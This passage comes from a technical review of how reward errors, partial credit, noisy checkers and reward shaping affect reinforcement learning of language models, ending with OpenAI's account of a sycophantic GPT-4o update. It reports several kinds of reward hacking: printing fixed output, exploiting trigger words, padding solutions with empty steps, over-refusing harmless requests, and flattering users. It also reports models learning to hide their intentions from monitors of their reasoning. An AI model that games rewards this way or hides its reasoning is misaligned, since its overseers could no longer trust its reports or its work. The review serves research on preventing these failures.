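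| Answer | Correct rewards | Mediocre answer set to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 × (−1) = −0.15 | 0.15 × (−0.1) = −0.015 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's score rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer becomes less likely at first. As the model comes to give the mediocre answer most of the time, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best answer's advantage shrinks from 1 to about 0.2. Training then almost stops for a while. With the wrong reward, the best answer becomes more likely from the start.

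Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability, p, shrinks. They measure the time until the average true reward comes close to the maximum (closer than the mediocre answer's reward). This takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with correct rewards, but at most a constant times p^(−1) if the mediocre answer gets the same reward as the bad ones. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, doubling only when p becomes about 10,000 times smaller.

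The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps and answers that share no features, so training on one doesn't directly change another's score. It also assumes one best answer, one mediocre answer with a positive reward, and other answers that all have the same reward of zero or less. The starting probabilities are tightly restricted. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below roughly one in a million, and the bad answers with a combined probability of 4 to 8 percent. Training still stalled in the simulations, which were far outside these limits, with the best answer starting at 5 to 15 percent, so the effect seems to be more general than the proof.

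Real answers do share features, which can shorten or lengthen the delay. If training on the mediocre answer also makes the best one less likely, the model may never reach the best answer. But rewarding the mediocre answer may be the only way to reach the best one when the two are very similar.

### Which reward errors do harm

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues derive five types of reward error.

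| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the model learns the bad answer |
| A bad answer that starts out more likely than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong reward that is below the starting average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the model almost never gives gets a wrong reward | Benign |
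| A mediocre answer that starts out more likely than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial: training can avoid a stall |

The guarantee for rare answers weakens over time because, in the proof, the starting probability that counts as safe shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments showed that policy invariance does not ensure good learning. In this simulation too, training is slower with the true reward, which ranks every policy correctly, than with a wrong one. The reward of −1 changes the ranking by making a policy that always gives the mediocre answer look as bad as one that always gives a bad answer, but this error speeds up training.

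### When partial credit helps

Partial credit deliberately gives unfinished work some of the reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes a binary reward, given only when a program passes every test, from a pass-rate reward, equal to the fraction of tests passed.

Shang and colleagues compared partial and binary rewards on instruction following. They tested pairs of instructions, adding the same pair to each of 4,000 prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. The partial reward was 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the binary reward was 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

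The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, in this case 96. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work well when the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, gave similar results.

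In the same Qwen experiments, the binary reward succeeded in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither instruction. When every answer in a group fails, they all receive the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from that group. If the model follows both instructions in one answer out of 1,000, for example, only about 9 percent of groups will contain a success.

Partial credit sometimes worked despite an unequal start. With two other pairs of instructions, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both instructions in each pair under partial credit, despite a large initial difference. The binary reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other. Shang and colleagues chose which pairs to report as representative examples, so the results show that these outcomes can occur but not how often.

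Partial credit may be necessary when full success is very rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained an agent to write programs that load data, train a model and produce predictions. An ordinary score would be zero if any step failed. The researchers had a separate copy of the language model insert print statements into the program, and gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for each expected message that appeared. If the agent had written the statements itself, it could have printed "loaded data" without loading anything.

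*Agnostics* (2025) describes a model that exploited partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B to write Lua programs and gave a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without an error but produced wrong output. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The resulting models scored lower on fully correct solutions than a comparison model.

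Counting passed tests can also give too much credit for easy ones. If nine of ten tests are easy, a program that fails the only hard one still gets 0.9. *Beyond Binary* (2026) therefore weights tests by difficulty. The reward can also change during training. Shang and colleagues cite work in which models that almost never gave a fully correct answer did better when trained first with partial credit and then with a binary reward than with a binary reward throughout.

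### Choosing a reward model by the harm of its errors

Developers usually compare learned reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of test examples in which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which leaves out a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the average score of the language model's own answers, because training usually makes such an answer less likely anyway. For example, if the average is 0, the preferred answer scores −2, and the rejected one scores −1, only ranking accuracy counts an error.

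Researchers tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ranking accuracy did. For Llama-3.2-3B, training with the reward model that had the best ranking accuracy improved the true reward by 0.278, while training with the one that had the best harm-aware accuracy improved it by 0.374, the most of all 13.

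The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. The reward model InternLM2-1.8B improved OLMo-2-1B more than any other reward model did (by 0.281) but made Llama-3.2-1B much worse (by 1.945). Its harm-aware accuracy was about 0.85 for both language models, so the measure did not predict this difference. Both kinds of accuracy predicted even less when the researchers calculated them on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts. Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a particular language model well.

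### Random errors in a check

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied checkers that make random mistakes. Their theory depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

which is how much more often the checker rewards a correct answer than a wrong one. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as J is positive, errors should slow learning without changing where it ends.

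Qwen2.5-3B was trained on about 10,000 Python problems, with the test results randomly changed. The table shows the share of 594 new problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
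| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change around J = 0 fits the theory well. But the runs lasted only two passes over the data, so they can't show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up. According to the theory, they would not fully catch up if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does.

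False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, possibly because learning speed is, in theory, proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 12.8 percent of answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.19 with 70 percent false negatives and 0.44 with 70 percent false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the false negatives. Once nearly all answers are correct, learning is faster with the false positives. False positives may therefore do more damage mainly on problems the model still usually gets wrong.

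Errors can also affect whole groups of answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In some runs, they randomly chose groups and reversed every test result in them. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the score without errors, which was 89.0 out of 100, and with 30 percent it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals are also consistent with somewhat larger losses.

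Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the average learning signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and still points in the right direction. Independent errors can scramble the ranking within a group. In a few runs with an error rate of 10 percent, reversing individual answers or tests lowered the best score from 90.0 to about 86, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 89.1.

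Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted their results. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. The researchers ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

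### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always calculate the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with one type of checker error at a time.

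Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Consistent false positives did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Nearly all answers then got the same reward, and progress stopped.

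In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it and mostly still reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output.

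Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average true advantage of responses that contain the trigger. Rewarding these responses makes performance collapse if they are common and usually worse than the model's other responses, but performance tends to level off if they are usually better. Rare triggers mattered less, but those that occurred alongside correct answers could still spread during training, so a false positive can be harmful even if the model seldom triggers it at first.

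The checker's error rate before training also didn't reliably predict how well the models would do. A checker that accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted both, but the models trained with it did worse.

Using the correct checker at every tenth step largely prevented performance from levelling off. The researchers had to use the correct checker at every second step to prevent the collapse with "python". Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

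Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real checkers. In one study, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. But not every weakness in a checker leads to this kind of failure. In another study, a model trained on MBPP's incomplete tests received a training reward that was 8.37 points too high, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

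### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer can give the wrong reward if the reference is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that many of the supposedly incorrect references used in earlier research were correct. That research had reported that models could learn almost as well from incorrect references as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4 percent of it, which left 12,769 maths problems.

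They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than when the reward checked only the format. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before training. When half of the reference answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

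Zhu and Kang's wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, so training consistently rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. This explains the apparent conflict with evidence that models tolerate random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on a maths benchmark only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. Tolerance of random errors also varies, and a Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent were reversed.

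The choice of model and benchmark can distort such comparisons. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a popular set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. Zhu and Kang used the same model but also tested it on competition problems published after its release.

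They found that ordinary human errors did similar harm. In a sample of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 contained mistakes. Across five models, training on the original sample gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on a version the researchers had corrected by hand.

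## Language-model experiments: adding rules and reshaping learned reward scores

A learned reward model gives each answer a score with no natural upper limit, and developers often change this score before training on it. Papers on language models use the word "shaping" for three different practices:

- *Transforming the score*, for example by capping it or passing it through a curve.
- *Adding rules*, so that the reward also depends on checks that someone has written.
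- *Rewarding separate steps*, so that the model gets feedback on parts of an answer as well as on the whole.

Unlike potential-based shaping, these practices usually come with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Transforming a score

An increasing transformation gives higher rewards to higher scores, so it never changes which of two answers ranks higher. It can still change which of two policies is better, because a policy's value is an average over many answers. Suppose one policy always gives answers that score 2, while another gives answers that score 0 or 5 equally often. The second policy has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. The logistic (sigmoid) function σ turns scores of 0, 2 and 5 into 0.5, 0.88 and 0.99. The first policy then has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.75.

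This matters because the model cannot learn to give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. Its capacity is limited, and developers usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, so training has to trade gains on some answers against losses on others. A curve that flattens at the top makes it more worthwhile to fix poor answers than to improve good ones.

The same property is useful for combining several reward models. In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed adding the logarithms of the scores' sigmoids instead of the scores themselves. Suppose answer A scores 2 for both helpfulness and safety, while answer B scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. Adding the scores puts B ahead, 5 to 4. With the log-sigmoid, A gets −0.25 and B gets −1.32, because B's high helpfulness score can no longer make up for its low safety score.

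### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used the sigmoid to limit reward hacking. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each new answer with answers to the same prompt from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

reward = average of σ(score of new answer − score of reference answer).

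Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

Subtracting the reference score, known as centring, shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so the best answer stays the same. But it changes where the scores fall on the sigmoid. At the start of training, the new and reference answers come from the same model, so most centred scores are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Without centring, if ordinary answers to a prompt all scored around 6, their rewards would all be about 0.998, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

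As the model improves, further gains in score add less to the reward. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. This weakens the incentive to pursue very high scores, which Fu and colleagues found to be less reliable. The reward model's predicted preferences matched another language model's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, a difference of only 1.4 points, but less well above that.

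Limiting the reward also helps PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns. Very large rewards make returns hard to predict, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². But with their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. Their training curves are better evidence, since the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR.

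In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Training on the raw score produced severe reward hacking. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, for example, the model strung together technical terms that made little sense. The table shows how often, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning. Fifty percent means no improvement.

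| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score kept within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0 |
| Score minus its running average, divided by its standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Keeping the score near its running average probably failed because the average rises with the model's scores, which raises the cap. Fixed caps on the score did reduce reward hacking in a separate test.

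Simple rescaling also worked well, which suggests that the shape of PAR's curve was not the main reason for its success. At any point in training, rescaling is a linear function of the reward, so it cannot change which policy has the higher average score. It does shrink the reward, which makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model relatively stronger. PAR does this too, since the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. But when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass over the data, the win rate fell with rescaling and stayed high with PAR, so the curve may matter more in longer runs.

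Measuring every method at the end of a fixed run also favours those that delay a collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best result reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before the answers get worse.

They then compared PAR with the raw score on four models, using a different dataset. With PPO and the raw score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, while both remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and found win rates of 70.0 and 71.5 percent, close to the automated judge's 68.5 percent.

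PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with the raw score and ended at about 62 percent with PAR. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 74 percent. PAR can weaken the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors, but it cannot correct them, because with a single reference answer it ranks all answers to a prompt in the same order as the reward model.

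### Adding rules to a learned score

A rule can correct how a learned reward ranks answers. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described *rule-based rewards* for safety training. A language model checked whether simple statements about each answer were true, such as that a refusal contained an apology or sounded judgemental. The software then added a weighted sum of the results to the learned score. Developers could change how a model refused requests by editing the rules instead of collecting new comparisons. But because the scores are added, a high enough learned score can outweigh a broken rule.

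Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, avoid this by applying the rule first. They studied maths problems, where rules and reward models tend to make opposite errors. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed about 32 percent of the correct ones. A reward model with a low passing score missed only 8 percent of the correct answers but accepted 46 percent of the wrong ones.

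Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), sorts a group of answers to the same problem into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each of these two sets, it places the learned scores on a scale q from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

- 1 − β + 2βq for answers that pass,
- −α + 2αq for answers that fail.

With α and β at 0.05, answers that pass the check get a reward between 0.95 and 1.05, and answers that fail get one between −0.05 and 0.05. The following example compares this reward with an equally weighted average of the check and the learned score.

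| Answer | Check | Learned score | Equal average | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 3 | 2 | 1.05 |
| B | Pass | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| C | Fail | 6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| D | Fail | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The average ranks C first, while HERO ranks it below A and B. HERO's ranking is a mistake if C is correct and the checker failed to recognise it. HERO can only rank C above other rejected answers, so it corrects false negatives only slightly.

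The learned score has much more influence when every answer in a group fails. The check alone would give the model nothing to learn from, but HERO still ranks the answers by their learned scores. GRPO then divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences among rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 to the usual scale. The learned score therefore determines the whole update for that group, however small α is.

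Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. The table shows average accuracy in percent, first on four easy-to-check benchmarks and then on two hard-to-check ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Learned score only | Check only | HERO |
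|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its advantage was much smaller when all the training problems were hard to check. The researchers classified a problem as hard to check if a generated answer had failed the checker, so some of these problems may instead have been hard to solve.

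A plain weighted sum of the two rewards brought almost no benefit over the check alone. The check alone scored 58.3 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 61.0 on one of the others. The weighted sum, tested with three weights, scored 55.9 to 58.7 and 60.2 to 61.4, while HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one did not clearly help either, so the method of combining the two rewards mattered more than the size of the reward model.

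Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the answers that failed. Using the learned score only for these answers raised accuracy on the hard-to-check benchmark from 62.2 to 68.4 percent. HERO also gives more weight to problems whose learned scores vary widely, which raised accuracy on that benchmark from 69.4 to 73.2 percent. In the paper's formula, this weight multiplies every reward in a group. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel it, so the software must apply the weight afterwards or skip the division.

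Training on the learned score alone could make accuracy collapse. On hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, however, fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy remained stable. The table's results for the learned score presumably come from before the collapse.

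Other hybrids, such as Pronesti and colleagues' G3PO, also put the check first. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method whose reward for good reasoning depends on the result of running the code.

### Rewarding separate steps

A single reward at the end of a long solution does not indicate which steps were good. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried to provide this information with a *process reward model*, which scores every step. To label its training data, they had a language model continue a solution eight times from each step, and they labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

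In one experiment, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained on maths questions. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. When scores for individual solution steps were added to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass over the data. Adding scores from an *outcome reward model*, which estimates whether the finished solution is correct, made no difference, probably because the training already used the actual result.

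The model had learned to add pointless steps. In one solution, it began with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the solution's total was 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5, so 42 pointless steps scoring 0.12 each would earn more.

The labels measure how promising a solution is so far, so the scores would be a natural choice of potential. But adding the full score at every step repeatedly rewards the model for remaining in a promising position, which is the same problem as with the soccer robot that kept touching the ball.

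Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. *Clipping* replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.78. Extra steps can no longer add to the total, but a solution with no intermediate steps avoids every penalty, so clipping may encourage the model to skip steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists too few steps as a known form of reward hacking, along with meaningless repetition.

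*Differencing*, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The table compares this method with a potential-based bonus on a four-step solution. The bonus uses γ = 1, and its potential is the score so far, except that it is set to 0.5 for the question and zero for the finished solution.

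| Step | Score | Delta reward | Delta total from this step on | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Whole solution | | 0.9 | | −0.5 |

Both columns of rewards telescope, so pointless steps no longer accumulate reward. The potential-based total is −0.5 for every solution to this question, because the model cannot change the question's potential. The Delta total is the score of the first step, which the model chooses. Differencing therefore limits how much the model can gain but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

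The fourth column shows what the model learns from each step. The Delta rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so the training signal for the step depends on that score and on whether the final answer is correct, but not on the scores of later steps. TAMER avoided loops of praise in much the same way, by never adding up future approval.

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the step scores then did little to improve accuracy. Accuracy was 30.3 percent with clipping, 30.7 percent with differencing and 31.4 percent with both, compared with 30.6 percent when only the final answer was rewarded. Across six models, using both changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely next word. When it sampled words according to their probabilities, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

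Another remedy is to judge a solution by its weakest step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues that replaced the sum of future step rewards with their minimum, which greatly reduced reward hacking. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model can no longer increase its reward by repeating steps.

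*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) proposes dividing the score of the finished answer among its phrases, instead of scoring steps separately. The division uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each phrase receives the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the phrases could be added. Suppose phrase A scores 2 alone, phrase B scores 1 alone, and together they score 5. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3 and B's is the remaining 2.

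The shares always add up to the score of the whole answer minus the score of an empty one, so splitting an answer into more pieces does not increase the total reward. If the reward model overrates an answer, the shares will contain the same error. Zhang aims to avoid scoring unfinished answers, which reward models do not see in training. But the standard calculation also needs scores for answers with phrases missing, so it does not avoid this problem by itself.

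### Can a potential-based term reduce reward hacking?

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes adding a learned shaping term to a reward model's score without changing the optimal policy. A small network learns this term from preferred and rejected answers to 64 kinds of task. Developers then freeze the network and train the language model on

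reward = learned score + 0.3 × shaping term.

A reward term that really left the best policy unchanged could reduce hacking only by changing how training proceeds, for instance by keeping the model from finding an exploit before training stopped.

Chu's term is less restricted than this. It adds up potential-based bonuses over all the words of an answer. With γ at 1, which Yang and colleagues report is standard for language models, the sum telescopes to

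potential of the finished answer − potential of the prompt.

Chu's proof treats the total shaping reward as independent of the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses. Grześ identified this problem in tasks that end and solved it by setting the final potential to zero. Suppose two answers have learned scores of 1.2 and 1.0 and final potentials of 1 and 2, and the potentials are multiplied by 0.3. Leaving out the prompt's potential, which affects both answers equally, the shaped rewards are 1.5 and 1.6, so the second answer now scores higher.

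The formula allows any preference between answers, since the final potential can be any function of the finished answer. If the final potential were zero, the term would be the same for all answers to a prompt and would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group. In practice, Chu's term therefore works like a second reward model, which can correct errors in the first but can also introduce new ones.

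The experiments used one base model, Llama-3-8B, with three runs per result. Adding the term to GRPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3 to 90.8 percent, and its accuracy on maths problems from 44.5 to 53.4 percent. When Chu replaced the original reward model with stronger ones, the improvement in win rate shrank from 6.5 points to 4.2 and 3.5. One would expect this if the term mainly supplied information that the original score lacked.

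Chu also argues that the term cannot make performance worse because it preserves the optimal policy. This would not follow even if the proof were correct, because perfect potential-based advice sometimes kept agents from learning in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. As evidence against reward hacking, Chu reports more varied wording and higher honesty and safety scores from a GPT-4 judge. This evidence is indirect because the experiments had no true reward to compare with the learned one.

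### Removing the parts of a reward that a model exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, openly change which policy is best. Their method looks for the parts of a reward that a trained model has exploited and penalises them in further training. It has four steps:

1. *Reconstruct the reward.* For each prompt, the software mixes one answer from the trained model with four from the model before training. A network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score, and so learns what training rewarded.
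2. *Split it into features.* A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into a small number of active features, expresses each score as a sum of contributions. A feature might correspond to repetition or unnecessary caveats.
3. *Flag suspicious features.* The researchers supply examples of reward hacking. The software flags a feature if it raises the scores of these examples and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.
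4. *Train again* on a corrected reward.

In the version that did best overall, the corrected reward is

unflagged contributions − η × flagged contributions.

Suppose a long answer gets 1.2 points for being helpful and 0.8 for padding, while a short answer gets 1.1 for being helpful. Under the original reward, the long answer scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.1. Ignoring the padding still leaves it slightly ahead, at 1.2 to 1.1. With η at 0.5, the padding becomes a deduction of 0.4 points, and the short answer scores higher, by 1.1 to 0.8.

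Beigi and colleagues first checked the reconstruction on five known reward models, where the rank correlation between reconstructed and original scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then tested the corrected reward on three kinds of reward hacking. In an artificial setting with a known true reward, the penalty reduced the gap between the proxy and true rewards from 1.86 to 0.41, while the best alternative method reduced it to 1.08.

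In another test, the model had learned to refuse too many requests. The penalty lowered its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while its refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. A cruder penalty could have discouraged all refusals, including the correct ones.

The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking, so developers must already know what the problem looks like. It also works only after a model has been trained. Like any added term, the penalty is a proxy, so a model could learn to avoid the flagged features and exploit others that the examples did not cover.

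Yang and colleagues make this argument about reward shaping in general. They say each added component gives a model something new to exploit, whereas a single reward for the final result offers fewer opportunities. Gao and colleagues' step scores are a clear example. But the language-model checkers in the previous section could also be exploited, and a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every answer fails. Many of the methods above therefore limit how much reward a model can get from the added term. HERO keeps learned scores within a narrow range, and differencing stops step scores from accumulating.

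Limits of this kind do not solve the problem of models learning to hide their intentions. Yang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for signs of bad intent in their written reasoning. Light pressure sometimes improved performance, but under strong pressure the models learned to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning. A penalty on visible signs of reward hacking can therefore remove the signs while the hacking continues.

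## Developers' reports: mixed rewards in production training

Companies that train commercial language models combine many rewards, and a few have published accounts of how this went wrong or how they tried to prevent it. These accounts describe real products, but each company writes about its own model, chooses what to disclose, and seldom reports retraining the model without the suspect reward.

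### A reward from thumbs-up ratings

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on rewards from various sources, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and answers that users like. The update it discusses added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy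 in check".

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.15 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.05 points. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. As with the weighted sums in the theory section, the outcome depends on the weights, which OpenAI did not publish.

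Before the release, OpenAI ran a broad range of automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

OpenAI inferred the cause afterwards, calls its explanation an early assessment, and reports no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. The evidence that the model became sycophantic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this reward caused it.

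The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the test also counted thumbs ratings. If users tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will probably do well in a test that uses the same ratings. Casper and colleagues warned about this circularity.

A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the A/B results looked good.

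### A style reward that spread

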